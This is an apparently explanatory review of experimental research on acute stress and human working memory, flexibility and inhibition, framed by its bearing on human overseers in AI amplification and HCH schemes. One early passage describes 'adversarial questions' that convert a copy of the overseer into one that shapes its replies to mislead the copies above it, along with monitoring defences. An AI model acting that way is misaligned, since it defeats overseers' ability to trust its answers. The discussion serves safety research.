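# Acute stress, negative affect and the accuracy of human reasoning

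## Why an overseer's stress matters, and how stress is studied

Acute stress is a reaction of body and mind to a threat, or to a demand that a person feels unable to meet easily. It lasts from a few minutes to about two hours. Psychologists have studied its effects on thinking for decades, mostly by frightening, embarrassing or slightly hurting volunteers and then testing them. They also study negative affect, which means unpleasant feeling such as fear, sadness, anger or disgust, whether or not the body shows a stress response. Both kinds of research bear on whether people give worse answers to questions that frighten or upset them.

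Whether stress makes people reason less accurately now also matters for AI safety, because several proposals in that field depend on overseers, people whose answers or judgements train or check an AI system. Overseers will have to read some unpleasant material, since making a system safe means dealing with questions about weapons, abuse and catastrophe. If distress makes their answers worse, the system will be trained on those worse answers.

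### One person, many copies

Amplification is the proposal in which the state of a single person matters most. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes giving an overseer AI assistants for tasks too large for anyone to perform or even judge alone, such as managing the security of a big computer network. The overseer receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion, passes it to an AI model and reads the reply, repeating this a fixed number of times before writing an answer. The model trains to imitate the answers that the person and assistants produce together. This makes it a better assistant, which improves the team's answers and gives the model better answers to imitate. To reduce the overseer's work, a second model learns to imitate the person's own decisions (which subquestions to ask, how to combine the replies), and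 this imitation then generates the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a hand-written algorithm replaced the human on toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network, so the results don't show how a real person would do the job, whether calm or upset.

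HCH is the idealised limit of this process. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man named Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh in effect consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH". A commenter gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove alone but could prove if he had three lemmas. He sends each lemma to a fresh copy, who may split it again. Asked about a tree ten levels deep, in which each copy thinks for a day and asks ten subquestions, Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, all by copies of the same man. A subject that rattles Hugh therefore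 rattles every copy that meets it. In a committee of different people, the steadier members might make up for the others, but copies lack that variety. How their errors travel up the tree is a separate problem. A trained model has no stress hormones, but it would reproduce whatever the overseer tended to write while rattled.

People discussing HCH have already identified a more dramatic hazard called adversarial questions, which change what the person answering wants. An ideological argument might convert one copy of Hugh. A proof might convince another that someone will torture him forever unless he gives a particular answer. Conceivably, a string of near-nonsense could affect a reader the way flashing lights affect someone with epilepsy. A converted copy no longer answers in good faith and may shape its replies to mislead the copies above it. The proposed defences include a rulebook under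 which the overseer declines political questions, a limit of about six common words on any message between copies, and extra copies who read the others' transcripts for signs of conversion. All of these use computing power or leave questions unanswered. Many people have been converted to ideologies, but nobody has yet produced a torture threat of this kind that withstands scrutiny.

This section concerns a milder and more ordinary failure, in which the overseer's goals don't change. She wants to give the right answer and believes she has, but she has dropped one of four conditions while working through the problem, or settled for the first answer that looked adequate. A monitor looking for changed loyalties would find nothing wrong with her answer. The two problems are connected through another defence against conversion, which is to choose a level-headed overseer and train the model only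 on that person's sober, professional thinking, leaving out the emotional reasoning of private life. This works only if the overseer can stay sober while reading something frightening, which experiments can test.

### Two bodily responses

The body reacts to a threat at two speeds. Within seconds, nerves signal the inner part of the adrenal glands, which release adrenaline and noradrenaline. The heart beats faster, blood pressure rises and the palms sweat. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) describe the slower, hormonal reaction in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to release a second one, which prompts the outer part of the adrenal glands to release cortisol into the blood. Cortisol frees stored energy by raising blood sugar, and it reduces inflammation. It rises over tens of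 minutes, so a person may feel calm again while cortisol is still high, which is one reason the timing of a test matters.

The best-developed account of how these chemicals might impair thinking concerns the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning, attention and working memory (the ability to hold a few items in mind and work on them). *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress* (Datta and Arnsten, 2019) describes the process inside single cells. A monkey can remember where a light flashed because a group of prefrontal neurons keep exciting one another after the light has gone. A moderate amount of noradrenaline keeps the connections between these neurons strong by acting on a receptor (alpha-2A) that holds potassium channels near the synapses closed. Under stress that the animal cannot control, the prefrontal cortex receives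 far more noradrenaline and also more dopamine. These high levels activate other receptors (alpha-1 and D1), which start a self-reinforcing build-up of calcium and of a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP. The potassium channels open, the connections weaken, the neurons fire less, and the memory of the light fades. Cortisol worsens the effect by blocking the transporters that clear away the excess noradrenaline and dopamine. This excess also strengthens the amygdala, which drives emotional reactions, and the striatum, which drives habits.

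The account began with studies of rats, and recordings from monkeys' neurons then supported it. Shansky and Lipps (2013), in *Stress-induced cognitive dysfunction*, also rely on research in rodents and monkeys. The evidence in people is more limited and mixed. Datta and Arnsten cite an experiment in which violent images lowered volunteers' performance on a working memory task and reduced activity in the outer, upper part of the prefrontal cortex. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, list three studies in which social stress raised activity in that same area. In their own experiment, with 86 male students, prefrontal activity tended to rise in the stressed group and fall in the unstressed one. The team says only that the data are compatible with the stressed men having to work harder for the same result.

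Stress does not always impair rodents' performance. *Individual differences in stress coping are linked to working memory performance* cites experiments in which forced swimming, footshock or restraint improved performance on tasks that need working memory or flexibility. Researchers often reconcile such findings by proposing an inverted U, in which moderate stress helps and too little or too much harms. *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* reports converging evidence for this pattern in memory, and the two kinds of noradrenaline receptor would explain it. But an inverted U can fit almost any result after the fact, unless someone has said beforehand where on the curve a given stressor lies. The biology therefore makes it plausible that an upset person thinks less well, but only tests of performance can show the size of the loss.

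### Producing stress on purpose

Experimenters need a stressor that works on nearly everyone and that an ethics committee will allow. They usually choose the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview. According to the review *The Trier Social Stress Test*, volunteers give a presentation and then do surprise mental arithmetic before a panel that offers neither feedback nor encouragement. *Cognitive appraisal modulates Theta Burst Stimulation effects on stress-reactive rumination and affect* describes a typical run. The volunteer has three minutes to prepare, then speaks for five minutes about his or her strengths to two people in white coats, who ignore every attempt at ordinary contact. For another five minutes, the volunteer counts aloud backwards from 2081 in steps of 13 while looking a panel member in the eye, starting again from 2081 after any mistake. The panel urges everyone to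 be faster and more accurate, however well they are doing. A camera runs throughout, supposedly so that experts in behaviour can study the film, and nobody says how long the test will last.

Labuschagne, Grace and colleagues, in *An introductory guide to conducting the Trier Social Stress Test*, call the test a reliable tool, but the amount of stress it applies differs between laboratories. Guo and colleagues ran a group version with two men at a time, separated by partitions. Each man spoke for two minutes and did subtraction for 80 seconds in front of a one-person panel. The control group read a science text silently and recited numbers, with no panel or camera. A control condition should match the stressful one in everything except stress, but silent reading also takes less effort than public speaking, so tiredness could be mistaken for stress. The team asked about tiredness and found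 no sign that it changed differently over time in the two groups.

The socially evaluated cold pressor test is quicker. In Akan, Yildirim and Wolf (2025), *The Reassuring Absence of Acute Stress Effects on IQ Test Performance*, 40 men each held a hand in water at 0 to 4°C for up to three minutes while a camera filmed them and an extra experimenter watched from a distance. Four weeks earlier or later, each man put his hand in warm water without being watched or filmed. According to the paper, being watched is essential because the pain of the ice water alone is not enough to trigger the cortisol response.

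In studies that use the threat of electric shock, the volunteer wears an electrode, usually on the wrist or hand, and does a task while periods when a shock may come at any moment alternate with periods the volunteer knows are safe. Few shocks are given, and most of the fear comes from waiting for them. An advantage of this method is that volunteers are afraid during the task, whereas the interview and the ice water are normally over before the test begins. Mood induction is gentler still. Volunteers watch a sad or disturbing film clip, look at photographs, listen to music or write about a painful memory, while a comparison group gets a neutral version.

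Experimenters then check that the procedure worked. For the interview and the ice water, they take saliva at several points, usually with a swab that the volunteer holds in the mouth for two minutes, and measure its cortisol. Many also record heart rate and blood pressure, and nearly all ask people how they feel. *Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding*, a recent experiment with ice water, used both saliva samples and a standard mood questionnaire, which volunteers filled in immediately before and after the procedure. In threat-of-shock studies, experimenters usually measure sweating and the strength of the blink that follows a sudden noise. Mood studies often rely only on what volunteers report, which is a weakness because someone who has just watched a film about a dying child can guess the purpose of the questionnaire that follows.

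These checks do not all measure the same thing. Dickerson and Kemeny pooled 208 laboratory studies and found that cortisol does not rise with every kind of stressor. In tasks where people were trying to do well, it rose when others could judge their performance or when they could not control the outcome. Tasks with both features produced the largest rises and the slowest recoveries. The Trier test is designed to have both. An overseer who reads a horrible question alone at a desk, and may skip it, faces neither and could be very upset without much cortisol. An overseer with a deadline and a supervisor who scores each answer is in a situation closer to the Trier test's interview. There are exceptions, and Datta and Arnsten describe an imaging study that tracked cortisol release in people who were only looking at violent images. But the interview experiments probably involve a stronger hormonal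 response than most reading would provoke.

The experiments also differ from an overseer's situation because the stressful interview has nothing to do with the memory test that follows it. Psychologists call emotion unrelated to the task incidental affect, and emotion caused by the task's content integral affect. A radiologist who is still upset about a quarrel at breakfast while reading scans has incidental affect, while a moderator distressed by a film of a killing that they have to classify has integral affect. The overseer's distress would mostly be integral, but most of the stress experiments produce incidental affect. It is not obvious which does more harm. Integral affect can carry information, since alarm at a proposal may be part of a sound judgement of it. But an overseer cannot escape it by waiting an hour, because it returns when they go back to the question.

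### Reading an effect size

Some laboratories count errors, while others measure reaction times or IQ. To compare their results, researchers use an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. The only difference is that g includes a small correction for small samples.

Suppose that unstressed people average 70% on a test, with a spread of 10 percentage points, and that stress lowers scores by an effect of g = 0.2. The stressed group then averages 68%, two points lower. If scores follow a bell curve and one person is drawn at random from each group, the gap between their scores averages 2 points in favour of the unstressed person, with a spread of about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2). The unstressed person would therefore score higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50%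 if stress had no effect. With an effect of 0.5, the stressed group would average five points lower and the unstressed person would score higher 64% of the time. With an effect of 0.8, those figures would be eight points and 71%.

The spread of scores matters as much as g. If the scores of a team of trained overseers have a standard deviation of only 4 points, a loss of two points is g = 0.5. Applying an effect size from students to specialists therefore requires knowing how much the specialists' scores vary. The strength of the stress response is not a reliable guide either, because a procedure can cause a lot of stress and still change test scores very little. In the experiment by Akan and colleagues, ice water raised ratings of difficulty, unpleasantness, stress and pain by d = 1.8 or more, and cortisol by about d = 0.9 or more at the two measurements that followed.

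Published effect sizes also tend to be too large, partly because small experiments can detect a small effect only when they overestimate it. Suppose an experiment compares 20 stressed people with 20 unstressed people, and the true effect is 0.2. With so few people, the estimate varies widely from one experiment to the next, and it passes the usual test of statistical significance only if it reaches about 0.64. Roughly one such experiment in ten will pass, and those that pass in the expected direction will all overstate the effect more than threefold. If journals publish only those, a reader who averages the published results will conclude that stress impairs reasoning substantially when the true effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 in separate groups, an experimenter needs nearly 400 people in each.

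Few stress experiments come near that. Testing the same people twice helps, because each person serves as their own comparison, but Akan and colleagues note that even with this design their 40 men were too few to detect an effect of 0.2. Small samples can mislead in both directions, so a null result from one doesn't rule out a modest impairment.

Selection can also happen within a single paper. Guo and colleagues compared their groups on ten measures of performance, seven from individual tasks and three from a cooperation game. The only significant difference (p = 0.044) was that the unstressed men's accuracy on a working memory task improved more with practice than the stressed men's did. If stress had no real effect and the ten measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40%. The measures overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower,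 and the team treated accuracy as the primary outcome for that task. They also report the nine null results and call the work exploratory, whereas less scrupulous researchers would have reported only the significant result. Some experimenters now publish their sample size, main outcome and analysis before they collect any data, which removes most of the freedom to select results. One large experiment of that kind usually deserves more weight than an average over many small ones.

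## Working memory and task switching after a stressful interview

Someone working through a problem has to hold its parts in mind and replace them as the work moves on. The n-back task measures how well people do this. Volunteers watch a series of letters or digits and decide whether each one matches the one n places earlier. Suppose the letters are K, T, K, R, T, R. In the 2-back version, the third letter is a match because the letter two places earlier was also K. The T in fifth place is not a match in the 2-back version, but it is in the 3-back version, because the letter three places earlier was also T. Memorising a fixed list does not help, because volunteers have to drop the oldest letter and add the newest at each step. Psychologists call this constant replacement "updating".

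Schoofs, Preuß and Wolf (2008), in *Psychosocial stress induces working memory impairments in an n-back paradigm*, randomly assigned 40 male students to the Trier interview or to a control condition, in which each man also gave a speech and did arithmetic but was alone in the room. This control matches the effort of the interview much better than silent reading does. Ten minutes afterwards, when cortisol normally peaks, the men began the n-back task, which had eight blocks of 24 digits, four 2-back and four 3-back. Each digit stayed on the screen for half a second, and about a third of the digits were matches.

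The stressed men answered 79.3% of trials correctly and the unstressed men 86.6%, so the stressed men made about 50% more errors. The gap is wider than it looks, because a man who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%. The difference in accuracy was d = 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen unstressed man would score higher than a randomly chosen stressed man about three times in four. The stressed men also took longer over their correct answers, by 164 milliseconds in the 2-back version and 131 in the 3-back, so they were not trading accuracy for speed.

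An effect that large from such a small experiment calls for caution. The final analysis included 19 stressed and 17 unstressed men, and their scores are compatible with any true effect from about 0.3 to 1.6. The team had excluded four other men, three of them from the control group, for pressing the same button throughout at least one block, which it attributed to poor motivation. Excluding more of these men from the control group than from the stressed group may have widened the gap in scores.

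The interview did not upset the men very much. On a scale from 1 to 5, the stressed men's average rating of their negative feelings rose from 1.43 to 1.67, while the other men's fell from 1.46 to 1.16. The men whose mood worsened most did not do worst on the task. Men with a larger rise in salivary cortisol responded more slowly, but cortisol no longer significantly predicted their speed once the analysis accounted for which group they were in.

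The slowing was clear only in the first block at each level of difficulty. The stress may have been wearing off, or practice may have made the task more automatic and so easier to do under stress. Schoofs and colleagues could not tell which, because every man started the task the same length of time after the interview.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Many used digit span, in which the volunteer repeats a growing list of digits forwards or backwards. Schoofs and colleagues say this test may be too crude to detect small changes in healthy young people, because it allows only two attempts at each length and counts only correct repetitions. They also cite two experiments in which volunteers searched a display for digits or letters they had just memorised. Stress impaired performance in one and a dose of cortisol impaired it in the other, but both effects appeared only when there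 were many items to compare. Some experiments with working memory found no impairment. In *The effects of acute stress on human prefrontal working memory systems* (2008), cold raised volunteers' cortisol and, in those who had brain scans, the signal from the prefrontal cortex. It did not affect performance, which depended on how demanding the task was. The paper suggests that people under stress may need the extra prefrontal activity to keep their thinking organised, much as the stressed men in Guo and colleagues' experiment may have worked harder for the same result.

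### The average over many experiments

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 51 studies with 2,486 participants. A meta-analysis averages results across studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This one groups the tasks by three abilities: working memory, cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or rules when the situation changes) and inhibition (both stopping an action one is about to take and ignoring a distraction). In the table, a minus sign means that stressed people did worse, and the interval is roughly the range of true averages that are consistent with the data.

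| Ability | Studies | People | Effect of stress (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 34 | 1,353 | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 6 | 280 | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Inhibition | 22 | 1,156 | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.09 |

The average effect on working memory is about a fifth of what Schoofs and colleagues found. Even this may be somewhat too large, because the 34 studies had only about 40 participants each. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas checked for selective publication by testing whether smaller studies reported larger effects. They found a weak tendency (p = 0.076), which weakened further when they removed one small study with an extreme result (p = 0.118). They concluded that selective publication is unlikely to explain their findings. That seems fair about whether an effect exists, but the test is less reassuring about its size, because it can easily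 miss moderate bias with only a few dozen studies.

Stress impaired performance more when people had to handle more material. The three psychologists counted a task as demanding if it pushed people to the limit of their memory span, required them to look three or more places back in the n-back, or imposed an equally heavy load in another way. The average effect was −0.30 on demanding tasks and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, on the rest. However, Schoofs and colleagues found as much impairment in the 2-back as in the 3-back, though their volunteers made many mistakes even in the easier version.

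More severe stressors also impaired working memory more. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas rated severity from 0, for procedures such as watching stressful videos, to 4, for 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war, for example. The Trier interview scored 3. The impairment grew by about 0.13 with each step up the scale, which implies that the interview impairs working memory by roughly 0.4 more than a stressful video does. But this comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks and volunteers, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigned people to a video or an interview.

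The largest estimated effect on working memory comes from a statistical model of the best-controlled studies. Each study received a precision score. Studies gained points for excluding people whose illness, medication or smoking might alter their response to stress, for letting volunteers settle in beforehand, and for using a severe stressor. They lost points for each mental task that came before the one of interest. For a high-scoring study with a demanding task, the model predicts an effect of −0.52, with an interval from −0.77 to −0.27. Careful methods reduce noise that hides real effects, but the score also rises with the severity of the stressor, so part of the larger effect must come from harsher treatment. The model also uses the predictors that worked best in these same studies, and such models usually predict new results less well. The figure of 0.52 is therefore better read as an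 upper estimate for a demanding task after a strong stressor.

### The part that cortisol plays

If cortisol caused the impairments, giving people cortisol as a drug should reproduce them. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas compared their results with an earlier meta-analysis of experiments that did this. Across all the abilities combined, stress had an effect of −0.15 (interval −0.26 to −0.05), whereas the drug had an effect of 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12). The drug had no measurable effect on cognitive flexibility. The doses were not too weak, since even 10 milligrams, a small dose in this field, raises cortisol four or five times as much as stress does.

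The drug impaired working memory at first and improved it after about an hour, while stress impaired it more after a longer delay. Studies in which stress raised cortisol more did not find significantly larger impairments.

A more likely explanation is that cortisol affects working memory only in combination with the faster response of adrenaline and noradrenaline. In *Cortisol-Induced Impairments of Working Memory Require Acute Sympathetic Activation*, Elzinga and Roelofs put volunteers through a psychosocial stress task and grouped them by whether their cortisol rose. Those with a rise showed impaired working memory during the stressful phase, when the faster system was also active. This agrees with Datta and Arnsten's account, in which noradrenaline and dopamine impair working memory and cortisol makes the impairment worse. The finding is not proof, because researchers can't randomly assign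 people to have a strong cortisol response, and those who have one may differ in other ways.

Elzinga and Roelofs's experiment is also unusual in testing people during the stress. *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* notes that researchers who adapt the Trier test to study working memory normally measure it afterwards. If impairment depends on the fast response, the published averages could understate how much people are impaired during the stress.

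### Disputes over what to average

In a commentary on the meta-analysis, Roos and colleagues objected that it pooled unlike tasks and unlike stressors, including stressors that the original studies had not confirmed with hormone measurements. Their main example was an experiment by Chajut and Algom, which had the largest sample and the largest effect among the studies of stopping an action. Its volunteers took a set of difficult tests and could choose to compare their scores with other people's. Roos and colleagues doubted that this counts as being judged by others. They also questioned whether the Stroop task belonged among tests of stopping an action. In that task, a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, which arguably has more to do with ignoring the word than with stopping an action.

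Shields and Yonelinas, in *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, answered by rerunning the analysis. Without the experiment by Chajut and Algom, the apparent benefit of stress for stopping an action fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and remained significant. Without any Stroop studies, it was 0.19 and no longer significant (p = 0.069), though only four studies were left. They defended including studies that had not shown a rise in cortisol because measuring it is expensive and some people, such as women taking hormonal contraceptives, may produce little of it even when plainly stressed. Studies with and without a confirmed stress response gave similar results for working memory (p = 0.73 for the difference).

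These replies answer the particular examples well, although a non-significant difference between groups of small studies doesn't establish that the groups are the same. The two sides disagree less on the broader point than it first appears. Shields and Yonelinas accept that their averages can't show definitively how stress affects any single task. They claim only to have estimated its effect on an ability that all the tasks in a group share. They also mention two conflicting results that should worry anyone who relies on these averages. One experiment found that stress made people better at stopping on a signal, and a later one by Roos and colleagues found that it made them worse at the same task. The meta-analysis doesn't explain why the results differ.

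Dang (2017) raised a more specific and more damaging objection in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary that shares its title with the meta-analysis. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas had reported that stress made people better at stopping an action (0.30) but worse at ignoring distraction (−0.21). Dang reviewed the 22 studies behind these figures and disagreed with how they had classified most of the tasks in the distraction group. Five of that group's 16 studies had used forward digit span, which most psychologists regard as a test of short-term storage. Others had measured simple reaction time, or how many words a person could repeat in order. Another four had used a task in which people press a key for every digit except one, which Dang considered a straightforward test of stopping an action.

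After Dang moved those four studies, the benefit for stopping disappeared. The recalculated effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.29. Dang thought only two of the studies left in the distraction group clearly belonged there, and their effects were in opposite directions.

Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the choices made in earlier research. He cited a standard handbook of neuropsychology for the claim that repeating digits forwards depends more on freedom from distraction than on memory. He also noted that scores on the key-pressing task correlate with scores on tests of sustained attention but not with scores on the usual tests of stopping. Finally, he argued that stress had affected the key-pressing task (−0.29) much as it affected the other distraction tasks (−0.18), and quite differently from the stopping tasks (0.30). This last argument is partly circular, because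 if the effect of stress helps to decide which group a task belongs to, the groups can be expected to differ in that effect.

Shields nevertheless agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition is still an open question. Dang did not dispute the finding on working memory but made it more precise. In the five studies of forward digit span, the average effect of stress was only −0.06, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.17. Forward digit span requires a person to store a list and repeat it in order, while the n-back and backward digit span also require the person to manipulate the stored information. Dang suggested that stress disrupts this manipulation and may not affect storage.

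### Holding and updating

Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues (2025), in *Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress*, tested that distinction in two ways. In their own experiment they used the reference-back task, which separates holding an item in memory from replacing it. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes the task. On each trial, an X or an O appears inside a red or blue frame, and the volunteer says whether the letter matches the one in the previous red frame. Suppose a red frame shows an X, and then a blue frame shows an O. The answer is "different", and the volunteer must keep remembering the X. If a red frame then shows an O, the answer is again "different", but the volunteer must now replace the X with the O. Both trials require the same judgement about the same letter, but only the red one requires updating.

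The task comes from a theory in which working memory has something like a gate, which must open to let a new item in and close to protect that item from whatever comes next. Frames normally change colour at random. In *Baseline-dependent effect of dopamine's precursor L-tyrosine on working memory gating*, the letters themselves are red or blue, with an even chance of either on each trial, so volunteers cannot prepare to hold or replace an item.

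Calderan and colleagues had each volunteer do the task twice, first in ordinary conditions and then during either a stressful procedure or a control procedure. This let them measure performance during the stress rather than minutes afterward, and compare each person's score with their own earlier one. Stress lowered accuracy on the trials that required people to keep an item in memory, but did not change reaction times.

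The team then fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence gradually and responds once there is enough. The model can distinguish someone who gathers evidence slowly from someone who gathers it at a normal rate but responds with too little. Stressed volunteers gathered evidence more slowly, especially on the holding trials, but required as much of it as everyone else before answering, so their extra mistakes did not come from carelessness or haste.

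In the second part of their work, Calderan and colleagues carried out a new meta-analysis of 42 studies, with 2,008 participants and 210 effects. They divided the tasks into those that require a person only to hold material in memory, those that require holding it despite competing material, and those that require both holding and updating it. Stress lowered accuracy only in the tasks that required updating.

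The two results seem to conflict, because stress impaired the trials in the experiment where people only had to hold an item, but did not impair the tasks in the meta-analysis that only required holding. One possible explanation is that stress makes it harder to protect an item when the task involves frequent replacements. Volunteers never have to overwrite the list in forward digit span, but in the reference-back task they may be told to overwrite an item at any moment, and a gate that fails to close properly would let the wrong letter in on a blue trial. This is only an interpretation, though it would also explain why stress affects the n-back.

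The new meta-analysis probably includes many of the experiments that Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas had already pooled, so the two do not independently confirm each other. But it better explains where the impairment occurs. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas had attributed the difference between tasks to the amount of material, but tasks with a heavy load often require updating as well. Repeating a long list of digits and doing a 3-back series may both fill a person's memory, but the later evidence suggests that stress should interfere mainly with the 3-back series.

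### Slower answers or worse ones

Experiments have produced different results on whether stress makes people slower, less accurate or both. In *I'm going to fail!*, Angelidis and colleagues (2019) made volunteers anxious about their mental performance and then gave them the 2-back and 3-back, sometimes with neutral or unpleasant distracters. With 45 stressed people and 41 controls, their experiment was more than twice the size of the one by Schoofs and colleagues. The stressed group took an average of 880 milliseconds to respond, compared with 740 for the control group, an effect of roughly d = 0.5. Accuracy fell from 87% in the 2-back to 72% in the harder 3-back, but stress did not significantly affect it.

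The slowing in this experiment, 140 milliseconds, is close to the 131 and 164 that Schoofs and colleagues found, but this experiment did not detect the loss of accuracy that they did. The stressed volunteers may have protected their accuracy by taking more time. Alternatively, the experiment may have missed a real loss, because accuracy varied a great deal from person to person, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 percentage points. A loss of seven points, as in the 2008 experiment, would be an effect of only 0.4 or 0.5 standard deviations, and an experiment with 86 people has about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. The result is evidence against a very large loss of accuracy, but it is compatible with a modest one.

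Calderan and colleagues concluded the opposite, that stress affects accuracy but not speed, and their result deserves more weight than either single experiment because they had far more data. Still, people can slow down to avoid mistakes or keep up their pace and make more of them, and different tasks encourage different choices, so an average over many tasks could easily miss a slowing that occurs in some. The safest reading is that stressed people process changing information less efficiently, and that the instructions and the time available influence whether they slow down or make more mistakes.

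### Switching to a new rule

Researchers have studied cognitive flexibility much less. In the usual test, volunteers sort cards that differ in colour, shape and number, and learn from feedback which feature counts. After a while the rule changes without warning. Someone who has been sorting by colour now hears that the choice was wrong and has to find the new rule. Psychologists count perseverative errors, the mistakes people make by continuing to apply the old rule.

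Shields, Trainor and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress impairs cognitive flexibility in men, not women*, gave a computer version of this game to 113 people at a Californian university. About half had just taken a group version of the Trier test. The others had read a scientific article aloud and counted forwards.

Overall, the stressed group made slightly more perseverative errors, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). Stressed men made about nine errors and unstressed men fewer than six (converted from the logarithms in the paper), an effect size of 0.68. Women made about seven errors whether or not they were stressed.

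The team had expected this, because rodent studies had suggested that stress reduces flexibility more in males. It also rightly tested the difference between the sexes directly, rather than just noting that one result was significant and the other was not. The evidence is still thin. Only 38 of the volunteers were men, and their scores are compatible with a true effect from almost nothing to about 1.3. Both the effect in men (p = 0.044) and the difference between the sexes (p = 0.040) only just reached significance.

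Other experiments are also inconsistent. Shields, Trainor and colleagues report that earlier studies with equal numbers of men and women found that stressed people solved fewer anagrams and thought less creatively. They suggest that those effects would have been larger in men alone. This may be true, but nobody has shown that the women in those studies were unaffected. In the meta-analysis, the proportion of men in a study did not significantly predict the effect on flexibility, though six studies are too few to rule out a difference between the sexes.

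Findings on sex differences in how stress affects working memory contradict one another. Two experiments from a single laboratory had found that stress impaired women's working memory and tended to improve men's. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas expected the same pattern but found the reverse. In their data, a study of men alone would show an effect about 0.44 worse than a study of women alone. They traced this to how researchers choose volunteers. Sex hormones alter the stress response, so laboratories that want a clean result often recruit only men, and these laboratories also tend to control other influences more strictly. Once the analysis accounted for each study's precision, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant. The evidence so far supports no general rule about whether stress impairs men or women more.

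Card sorting also measures only one aspect of flexibility. In other experiments, people know when the task is about to change, for example from judging whether a number is odd to judging whether it is large. Researchers then measure the switch cost, which is how much longer people take on the first trial after the change. Shields, Trainor and colleagues point out that their result may not extend to switch costs. A person could be slow to notice that a rule has stopped working but still change tasks promptly when told to.

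### The size to expect

The best-supported estimate of the effect on working memory in general is about 0.2. It rises to about 0.3 when the task is demanding, though results from Calderan and colleagues suggest that this applies mainly when people have to update what they are holding in mind. In the n-back scores that Schoofs and colleagues recorded, the standard deviation within each group was about 7.7 points, so an effect of 0.3 would lower accuracy from 86.6% to about 84.3%, or one additional mistake in every 43 trials. The seven-point loss they reported is probably an overestimate, although a severe stressor and a hard task might produce a loss of around four points. The expected loss is close to zero when people only have to hold a short list without changing it.

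Cognitive flexibility has the largest average effect, at 0.3, but the weakest evidence. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas calculate that a single experiment would need 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and their six studies had 280 in total. The true effect could be negligible or twice the average, and if journals have favoured positive results here too, it is more likely to be below 0.3 than above it. No figure for inhibition is defensible yet, because the reported benefit disappears when the tasks are sorted in a different but reasonable way.

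## How long the impairment lasts

The averages for working memory combine tests that people took during the stress, a few minutes after it, or most of an hour after it. If the effect changes over that time, the loss could be larger than the average of 0.2 at some points and absent at others.

Geißler, Frings and Domes (2025), in *The effects of stress on working-memory-related prefrontal processing*, gave volunteers the n-back 20 minutes before a stressor and again 4 and 24 minutes after it. For 28 people the stressor was the socially evaluated cold pressor test, and another 28 had warm water instead. They measured activity in the prefrontal cortex with near-infrared light, which passes through the skull and shows how much oxygen the blood there is carrying. They also tested saliva for cortisol and for alpha-amylase, an enzyme whose level tends to follow the level of noradrenaline in the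 brain.

From 14 minutes after the ice water, the stressed group had more cortisol than the controls. Neither their alpha-amylase nor their n-back performance changed detectably. Prefrontal activity during the 3-back fell more in the stressed group between the first test and the last, but the difference was marginal. The researchers interpreted this as tentative evidence that cortisol interferes with the prefrontal cortex. But prefrontal activity tended to rise under stress in Guo and colleagues' experiment, and it did rise in the 2008 experiment with cold. Since the direction of the change varies between experiments and performance did not detectably change, the brain measurements don't show that the stressed volunteers were thinking worse.

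The lack of an effect on performance is weak evidence too. A comparison of 28 people with 28 others has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A score from before the stressor raises that chance, but probably not enough to make a null result convincing.

### Two windows

The experiment tested a hypothesis from Geißler and colleagues' *Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023), a systematic review of experiments with the Trier interview and ice water. Those experiments had produced every possible result, including no effect. Geißler and colleagues propose that much of the disagreement comes from differences in when people took the test. On this account, noradrenaline impairs working memory for about ten minutes after the stress ends. Performance then recovers, until cortisol impairs it again from about 25 minutes.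 The hormone timings come from *Towards a Holistic Model of Time Dependent Stress Effects on Working Memory*, a summary of Geißler's current project published by its funder, the German Research Foundation (DFG).

| Time since the stressor ended | Stress hormones in the brain | Predicted effect on working memory |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | Noradrenaline is high, and stays high for 10 to 15 minutes | Impaired |
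| 10 to 25 minutes | Noradrenaline falls back while cortisol climbs | Little or no impairment |
| From about 25 minutes | Cortisol is at its highest between 25 and 45 minutes | Impaired again |

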